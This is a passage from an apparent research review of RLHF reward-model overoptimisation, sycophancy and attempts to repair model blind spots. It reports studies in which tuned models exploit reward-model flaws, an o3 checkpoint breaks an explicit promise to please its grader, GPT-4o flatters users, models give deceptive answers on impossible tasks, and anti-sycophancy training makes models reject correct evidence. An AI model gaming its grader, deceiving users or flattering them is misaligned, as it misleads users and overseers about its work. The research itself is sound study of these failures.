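Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the scores that both reward models gave its answers.

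The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant *a* describes how fast the gain builds up, and *b* describes how fast it wears off. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the optimisation pressure.) The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond these points, the formulas predict worse answers than the starting model's.

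The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. If *b* halves and *a* stays the same, the best-of-N peak is twice as high and twice as far from the starting model. A better reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the answers get worse.

Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, picking high-scoring answers would still raise the gold score, only by less than expected. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training data, and tuning then produces answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

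A KL penalty didn't help in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods such as direct preference optimisation well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

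Fresh ratings might delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model trained on new ratings for each round. The final gold score would be *b* *d* log *k* higher than with a single round, so four rounds would add about 1.4 *b* *d*. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round.

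These results all concern average quality, and they treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation, since real labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the gold model rewarded rhyme in poems that shouldn't rhyme, its score would go up as the blind spot got worse. The experiment therefore measures the harm from a reward model that copies its raters badly. Any harm from raters who are wrong would be additional.

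Hou and colleagues tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on more than 200,000 prompts and evaluated it on tests with known answers, mainly in mathematics, science and programming. Its reward rose steadily throughout training, but its results on most of the reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

Generating more answers to each prompt during training also had a limited effect. The averages below cover five tests, on which the model averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

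| Size of reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model helped more than the extra answers did. But on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave better results, and performance dropped significantly with 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference data. AlignBench is closer to what raters judge than a mathematics test is, but it also reports only an average score.

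### More prompts for the same reward model

Adding unlabelled prompts to the last step of RLHF is another way to optimise for the same score. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tried this in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding five million new prompts to an original one million. A model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their general test with or without the new prompts. With them, its results peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

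The reward came from a model that compared each answer with a reference answer. A score above 0.5 meant the model rated the new answer as better. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which was suspicious because the references were either correct solutions or the best of several attempts. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references but contained patterns that raised the score. This happened more often at higher scores.

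The researchers kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. On a model with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the average score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. When training began with programming and mathematics, the average rose to 35.4. Human judges also preferred the combined method, by 67.6 points to 64.4.

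The smaller model performed worse when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. They had ranked the prompts by score, so each increase also added prompts on which the reward model was easier to exploit. The drop therefore doesn't show that a larger number of prompts is harmful in itself.

One category in their tests, instruction following, is fairly close to the failure on unrhymed poems. On the larger model, the combined method changed the instruction-following score by −0.4 points on one test set and +0.1 on the other. Human judges scored it 1.6 points higher, which could easily be chance. The overall average rose, but there was no clear change in instruction following, the category most like a blind spot.

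The selection method would also tend to skip any blind spot that the reward model shares. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent argument for walking to the car wash, that prompt won't be in the lowest tenth. Leaving it out keeps training from reinforcing the mistake, but it also gives the model no practice at the right answer.

The ByteDance experiment also compared sources of reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, results improved throughout training. They improved until about step 2,800 where a reward model compared answers with a known solution, and until about step 2,100 where the reward depended on learned preferences alone, after which they declined. Reinforcement learning therefore scaled best with answers a program could check, but those results were averages for tasks such as programming, whose requirements are explicit enough to test.

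### More comparisons

More comparisons of the same kind help at first. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data led to higher gold scores. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how quickly this benefit slows down. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. If an answer appears in no comparison, the data give no reason to think it better or worse than average. A set of *M* comparisons can include at most 2*M* different answers, so the most that a developer can hope for is to find the best of those. They prove that the average gain Δ over the starting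 model can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, *K* is the limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the maximum gain. If *K* is the larger, optimising harder can't raise that maximum and risks overoptimisation. If the number of comparisons is the constraint, doubling the gain requires raising that number to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

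They tested the prediction by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and training much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The small models' best gains closely followed the predicted curve. A curve based on the plain logarithm of *M* fitted almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence that growth is slow than that this exact formula is right. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. As in the earlier OpenAI experiment, they measured average quality by another model's standard, and the labels contained no errors that raters share.

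Reward models trained on real preference data also tolerate random errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed some of the choices in four public datasets. With 30% reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predictions moved towards 50%, which affects later tuning. If 80% of raters prefer the right answer, the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a lead of 1.39 points. Reversing 30% of the choices at random reduces its share to 62% and its lead to 0.49. The reward model still scores the right answer higher, but a developer needs a larger β to get the same effect. A mistake that most raters share would give the wrong answer the lead.

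The content of the comparisons can matter more than their number. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, Shen, Sharma and Qin found that 10,000 examples from the SafeRLHF dataset gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Adding more examples from the same dataset improved accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset, but it often failed to improve results on RewardBench and sometimes made them worse. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. For a fixed number of training examples, a reward model learned more from many questions with a few solutions each than from fewer questions with many solutions. Neither group tested for particular blind spots, but both results suggest that adding similar examples is a poor way to cover prompts missing from the data.

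### Fifteen million votes

The largest experiment on comparisons also included tests more closely related to blind spots. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. The answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested the trained reward models in three areas.

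The first question was whether a reward model could detect a bad answer that looked good. Some of the bad answers contained planted factual errors, and others were well written but off-topic or incomplete. Models of every size improved steadily as the number of training pairs grew. This is direct evidence that more comparisons can help a reward model detect flaws in polished answers.

The second area covered tasks with a definite right answer, such as programming, mathematics and instructions whose completion a program can check. Here the benefit of training on more comparisons depended on the size of the model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these tasks. The 7-billion model improved a little on two of the tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.

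The third area was agreement with the preferences of people or GPT-4 on open-ended questions, where more data brought no lasting improvement at any model size. Style explains part of this, because some of the judges liked longer answers, while the reward models became less influenced by length as training went on. After the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more data still didn't help, and they couldn't explain why.

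Their results on length show how more data can correct a shortcut. Early in training, the reward model correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which readers had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model seems to have started by favoring longer answers, which worked for most pairs, and improved because the data also contained exceptions. Preference data with few requests for unrhymed poems would contain few exceptions to a rule that favors rhyme.

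Wang and colleagues then trained the reward models on ordinary preference data, both with and without first training them on the 15 million votes. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two tests after correction for style. Guessing would score 50%.

| Later preference data | Detecting polished but wrong answers: without → with votes | Choosing the answer that followed the instruction: without → with votes |
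|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 83.1% → 89.8% | 59.2% → 63.6% |
| 100,000 pairs | 87.3% → 88.1% | 60.6% → 64.3% |
| 800,000 pairs | 87.9% → 87.5% | 64.3% → 65.4% |

The votes helped most when the later dataset was small. With 800,000 later pairs, they made almost no difference to the first test. The best of these reward models still chose the polished but wrong answer about one time in ten. They did much worse at choosing the answer that followed a checkable instruction, where the best was right only 65% of the time. A reward model with that weakness could easily score a rhymed poem highly when the prompt asked for an unrhymed one.

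These tests measure blind spots more directly than a general average does, but they cover only the reward model. A language model tuned against it might never produce the kinds of wrong answer in the test, or might produce others that the reward model misses. Stack Exchange voters also tend to know the subject, and they aren't comparing a chatbot's answers, so a reward model trained on fifteen million comparisons from hurried crowdworkers might have learned something else.

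### Larger and more heavily tuned language models

Larger language models usually give better answers but may gain less from human ratings. Hou and colleagues tuned models of different sizes against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Larger models start with higher scores, so they have less room to improve, and a reward model much smaller than the language model may miss the language model's remaining mistakes.

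A larger language model doesn't protect against a faulty reward model. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. The gap between its score from the small reward model and its gold score was also almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than current models.

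In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how models respond to questions they can't answer. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, meaning that the model declined to answer or didn't address the question. Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. The models still made mistakes on easy questions, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

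Counting confident mistakes separately from failures that a user can see comes closer to measuring blind spots than an average score does. However, many of the mistakes probably came from missing knowledge or skill, in which case they aren't blind spots. The later GPT models were also larger and more heavily tuned, so their results don't distinguish the effects of size from those of tuning.

That study's most recent GPT model was GPT-4, and newer models show that the loss of avoidance isn't inevitable. On BullshitBench, the leading laboratories' later models mostly reject nonsense questions more often than their early ones did. But on a test of factual knowledge, Claude Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.8 and also more wrong ones, so the old pattern hasn't disappeared.

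### Learning to please the grader

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it because it flattered users. The model praised poor ideas, validated doubts, and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

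The new ratings added a different kind of feedback, because users were judging replies to their own messages. Results looked good on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model. General measures of quality rose or held steady while sycophancy got worse. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since several things changed at once.

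Reinforcement learning can also make a model pay more attention to whatever scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in training, from a run aimed at capabilities with no safety training. This is hard to test because a model trying to help the user and a model trying to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

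The researchers gave two copies of a checkpoint different false beliefs by training them on invented articles and memos. The first copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second was taught the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If beliefs about the grader didn't affect the model's behavior, the two copies would break the promise about equally often.

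| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests using harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict only between users and the leadership, the results changed little during training.

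These tests don't measure blind spots. In the promise task, the model often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning, so it had not overlooked the request. But a user might see the same outcome as from a blind spot. In one example that the researchers picked out, a user asked for an odd number, and data attached to the prompt showed that a grader would reward an even one. The late checkpoint gave an even number.

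If a model works this way, better ratings might change its answers only where it expects someone to check them. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more kinds of training tasks may not solve the problem either. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants also gets the highest score on the new tasks, so training gives no advantage to a model that is trying to help.

More varied training could even strengthen the tendency to work out what the grader wants, because doing so is useful on every task, whereas a habit that suits one kind of task is useless on another. *Physics of RL* develops this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model in which sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a formal framework, published by van der Weij and colleagues in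 December 2026, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help to test the hypothesis. If it is right, developers who add varied prompts to improve coverage will have to watch for this effect.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training did not make Olmo side more with the grader. Evidently, this kind of training doesn't always produce a model that puts its grader first, but the finding doesn't refute the o3 result because the two models were trained differently.

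## Which changes remove a blind spot, and what they cost

The scaling experiments mostly gave models more of the same training. Repairs change what the training contains, for example by adding prompts the model fails on or by scoring something raters overlook. Some repairs have cut a failure by more than half, but the improvements carry over less reliably to new cases, and several repairs have made models worse at something they used to do well.

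### Examples written for one failure

A developer who knows about a failure can write examples of the right behaviour and train the model on them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this for Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Instruction tuning had made the smallest of these models repeat a user's opinion 26.0% more often. That tuning trained the model to imitate example answers and used no preference data, so ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy.

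The researchers turned items from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way. The user's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, so a model that always agreed or always disagreed would do badly.

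For each model, the researchers first removed the claims it got wrong when no user gave an opinion. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't use that claim to learn to rely on its own knowledge, and may learn to answer at random whenever a user states a view. Without this filter, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training, so the method is better suited to blind spots than to gaps in a model's knowledge.

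Training took only 1,000 steps, and the improvement carried over to two kinds of question that weren't in the training data. On matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. The second kind of question used absurdly false sums that the user claimed to believe. Before training, all but the smallest model usually agreed with these sums. Afterwards they rejected nearly every one, while the smallest model began to agree with all of them. Wei and colleagues didn't test true sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise those even without a user's opinion, so a model that had only learned to disagree would also have scored perfectly.

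A later attempt on a harder task achieved much less. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will "prove" mathematical statements that researchers have altered to be false. The researchers built a set of about 13,000 problems and trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a selection from it, 90% of which targeted this failure. Training reduced the share of false statements the model accepted only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Its score for solving problems rose from 33.6% to 37.9%, so it hadn't simply learned to reject everything. Finding the flaw in a theorem can take as much skill as proving one, and a small model may lack that skill.

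Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reduced sycophancy without giving the model any correct answers. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times while a user pressed for one answer. Each time, it also predicted how the 64 answers would split between "true" and "false". An answer earned a reward if it was more common than predicted. For example, if 40% of the answers were "false" but every prediction was 25%, each "false" earned ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each "true" lost 0.22. A second term rewarded accurate predictions.

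After this training, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure on 4% of questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly worked about as well. But three of the four other small models showed no significant change on the same questions. The method also works only if the model sometimes gives the right answer, because if all 64 answers recommend walking to the car wash, there is no better answer to reward.

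### Cleaner comparisons and better-equipped raters

Another repair is to check the preference data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public datasets did not improve their reward model. With checked pairs, the model kept improving as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the collection, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

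People first carefully labelled a small set of pairs. The researchers looked for pairs in this set that the current reward model judged wrongly, then fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled the new pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers repeated this eight times, which focused much of the new data on the reward model's known errors. However, the search can only target errors that the human-labelled pairs expose. For example, if those pairs include no errands with a hidden requirement, the search won't target them.

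Reversing the recorded choices in the pairs that failed the checks improved the reward model further. Reversing random choices would not have helped, so the recorded choices in those pairs were probably wrong more often than right.

The researchers also compared three ways of equipping human raters:

| What the raters had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
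| Also AI-written notes on the prompt, with guidelines for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, with strict rules for using them | +3.2 |

The raters labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and the sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is much too large for that. In a related experiment, language models working without human guidance added only 0.1.

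For a question with a hidden requirement, the AI-written guidelines could matter more than the tools. If the guidelines state that the car has to be at the car wash, a hurried rater no longer has to think of it. But if the AI has the same blind spot as the model in training, it will leave out the requirement, and raters may trust the incomplete guidelines.

The finished reward model was much less swayed by style. When the wrong answer was presented more attractively, it chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the company's earlier reward model, which used the same base. Its score for judging whether answers followed precise instructions rose from 42.5% to 66.2%. Despite this large gain, it still failed about a third of these tests, so it could still reward a rhymed poem when the prompt forbids rhyme.

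A developer can also start from a bad answer and look for the comparisons that caused it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, represent each comparison by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the chosen answer and for the rejected one. They search for a small set of comparisons whose weighted average difference comes closest to the bad answer's features. They then train the reward model to unlearn those comparisons and tune the language model using the new scores. A penalty discourages changes to answers that were already good.

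This penalty directly guards against side effects, and the researchers report an overall improvement. However, they used other reward models to decide which answers were bad, so they would miss any fault those models share. The method also assumes that the data contain misleading comparisons. If a blind spot exists because relevant comparisons are missing, there is nothing to unlearn, and the developer has to add them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their counter-examples.

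### Checklists and written principles

A checklist makes a requirement count even when a rater would have overlooked it, but an answer that fails the requirement can still win if it does well on the other items. Suppose a rubric for the car wash question has five equally weighted items, and one is that the car reaches the car wash. A fluent argument for walking could meet the other four and score 80%, beating a clumsy answer that recommends driving but scores 60% because it fails two items on style. To prevent this, the developer has to make the requirement decisive, for example by giving zero to any answer that fails it.

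After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training its next main model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

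The trials with real users make it unlikely that the improvement was limited to a few test prompts. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward. OpenAI also didn't report how often GPT-5 disagrees with users who are right. Anthropic trains its models on written principles, and they improved greatly on nonsense questions, but it hasn't disclosed which change produced the improvement.

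Principles can also reward the wrong behavior. Rubrics that stressed empathy and social harmony made a small Llama model agree inappropriately more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers audit the rubrics they give to automated judges, as well as auditing and reweighting preference data. An audit should include cases where a rubric's requirement doesn't apply, because GPT-5.4 marked nearly all correct answers wrong in such cases when its notes described the requirement.

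### Tasks whose right answer is known in advance

The program Heuser used to count rhymed poems could be used, with little change, to reward unrhymed ones. Alone, it would give the highest reward to any unrhymed text, even one that isn't a poem, so a developer would also need some measure of quality. The training would have to include requests for rhymed poems too, or the model might stop rhyming altogether.

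No program can check in general whether an answer addresses the point of a question. A developer can write questions with hidden requirements and have a program check the answers for a word such as "drive", but a person or another model has to notice each requirement first. A model could also earn the reward by learning to always recommend driving. Matched pairs of questions would prevent that shortcut, because "drive" would be the wrong answer to one question in each pair. It is not known whether training on such pairs would teach a general habit of checking what a plan requires.

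Requests that can't be met are easier to create, because the developer knows what is missing. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI set coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, disabled tools it needed, and deleted important content from users' requests. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. This fills the gap left when every training problem has a solution.

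The table compares the new model with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The first three rows give the share of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The last row gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model failed to identify as unanswerable on AbstentionBench, a public test that includes questions with false premises and questions with missing information.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
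|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. Failures fell by about 90% on the missing-image test, but by only 16% on AbstentionBench. The model may have learned to recognise particular kinds of impossible task much better than bad questions in general, although AbstentionBench may also be harder. The training addressed blind spots directly, since o3 could presumably tell that an image was missing. But all four figures come from requests that the model should have declined, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

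### Whether a repair only moves the failure

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Scott Alexander argued on the blog Astral Codex Ten that careless RLHF would cycle a model through the same faults. People want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, but these aims can conflict. Punishing unhelpful answers makes false ones more likely, and punishing false answers makes offensive ones more likely. Alexander thought careful training could succeed, and that some examples would make the model genuinely better.

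The formula for the tuned model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives an unhelpful answer 60% of the time, a false one 30% and a good one 10%. If training eliminates the unhelpful answer and leaves the scores of the other two unchanged, the false answer rises to 75% and the good one to 25%. To keep the false answer from becoming more common, training must also score the good answer above it, which is possible only if raters or some other check can tell the two apart.

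Alexander also wrote that in one experiment Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had needed 6,000 examples of failure to halve its model's failures per unit of time, and guessed that another 6,000 might halve them again without ever reaching zero. Later in the post, Alexander described the result as halving the "failure rate", which is a different and stronger claim.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. A language model continued stories, and a classifier was meant to reject continuations in which someone got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers then trained it on those examples. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so Alexander was wrong to call this RLHF. The contractors contributed about 6,400 training examples, and GPT-3 added another 12,500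 by paraphrasing some of them.

After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool that suggested word changes, and from 20 to 44 without it. Alexander's earlier account on Astral Codex Ten, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, also gives 13 and 26 minutes. The classifier showed no improvement on ordinary story continuations, where it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, but two misses are too few to detect a halving of the miss rate.

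Redwood Research later said its original announcement had been too positive. It suspected the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Contractors had reused simple tricks, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. After about 40 minutes of searching, a team member wrote a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

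The experiment is stronger evidence that patches leave other failures in place than that they create new ones. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of its remaining weaknesses were there from the start. The experiment is also weak evidence about current language models. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and many of its mistakes probably came from not understanding the story, which makes them failures of ability rather than blind spots.

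OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced. The reduction was about the same for conversations that users had flagged for errors, ordinary factual questions, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If OpenAI had only patched the known failures, the flagged conversations should have improved more. The new model did significantly worse than the old one in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI didn't see this decline in trials with real users. OpenAI doesn't identify the cause of either change, so there is no evidence that reducing factual errors led to the worse results on self-harm.

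### Over-correction

The best-measured side effect is over-correction. Training a model to give in to users less often can make it reject their corrections. Wei and colleagues trained models on data in which a user's opinion was unrelated to the truth, but real users often have information that the model lacks.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests whether models trained against sycophancy also reject correct suggestions. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user who suggested the right answer. Models trained on examples against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Asking a Llama 2 model to reason step by step raised acceptance to 75.2% but did little to stop sycophancy. A model that accepted every suggestion would score 100%, and because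 the users gave no evidence, some of the rejections may have been reasonable caution.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to pressure and to evidence separately. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train four small models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both, then tested them on new questions. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Ideally, the model gives in to pressure less often and accepts evidence more often.

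| Questions | Trained to resist pressure: gives in / accepts evidence | Trained to do both: gives in / accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model only to resist pressure did more harm than good, though a developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a 33-point improvement. Across all four models, giving in became less common after this training on 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less likely to accept evidence. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training and gave in more often on every question set afterward.

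Training for both goals helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the two behaviours still didn't improve together. The researchers found that many of the same parts of the network drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one alone. Reducing sycophancy doesn't have to make a model stubborn, though, as the first three rows of the table show. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived would also avoid making the model stubborn if a developer could apply it only when the user is wrong.

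The trade-off also depends on whether the model can finish its reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when it can't, giving in to pushback and correcting itself behave like a single tendency to change its answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When it can, the two are distinct, and self-correction is the larger effect. Researchers should therefore allow full replies and report both how often the model abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at first, and pushback makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct half of its wrong ones. It loses 8 points of accuracy and gains 10, for a net gain of 2. Someone who measured only the abandoned answers would wrongly conclude that pushback lowered accuracy.

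*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests another way to detect over-correction: present the same answer once as the user's opinion and once as the view of a reliable source. If a repair makes the model less likely to accept the answer in both cases, it has probably made the model more stubborn. If acceptance falls only when the answer is the user's unsupported opinion, the model has become better at telling the two cases apart.

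### How to judge a claimed repair

Four checks cover the most common ways in which a repair can look better than it is.

1. **Compare the model with the checkpoint from just before the repair.** Use the same prompts and settings for both. A comparison between two released models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, includes every other change that the developer made. A third copy that has had the same amount of ordinary training would show whether the new content mattered or any extra training would have helped.

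2. **Use fresh wordings and new cases.** Write them after the developer has fixed the training data, and include some that differ from the training examples in more than wording. For the car wash question, these could be errands with other objects and other kinds of hidden requirement. If the model improves only on close copies of its training examples, the blind spot is still there.

3. **Include matched cases where the old answer is right.** Someone who wants a gift card from the car wash should still walk, and someone who asks for a sonnet should usually get rhymes. Score each pair together, as in the paired test described earlier. Mytsyk and colleagues found out why this matters when one version of their reward made a model give the same answer to every question. The model stopped changing its answer under pressure, so by the usual measure its sycophancy had fallen sharply. Its accuracy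 had dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

4. **Sample each prompt repeatedly, and use many prompts.** To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a tester needs about 200 independent answers from each version. Even 300 answers without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%. If all 300 answer the same question, they provide no evidence about any other.
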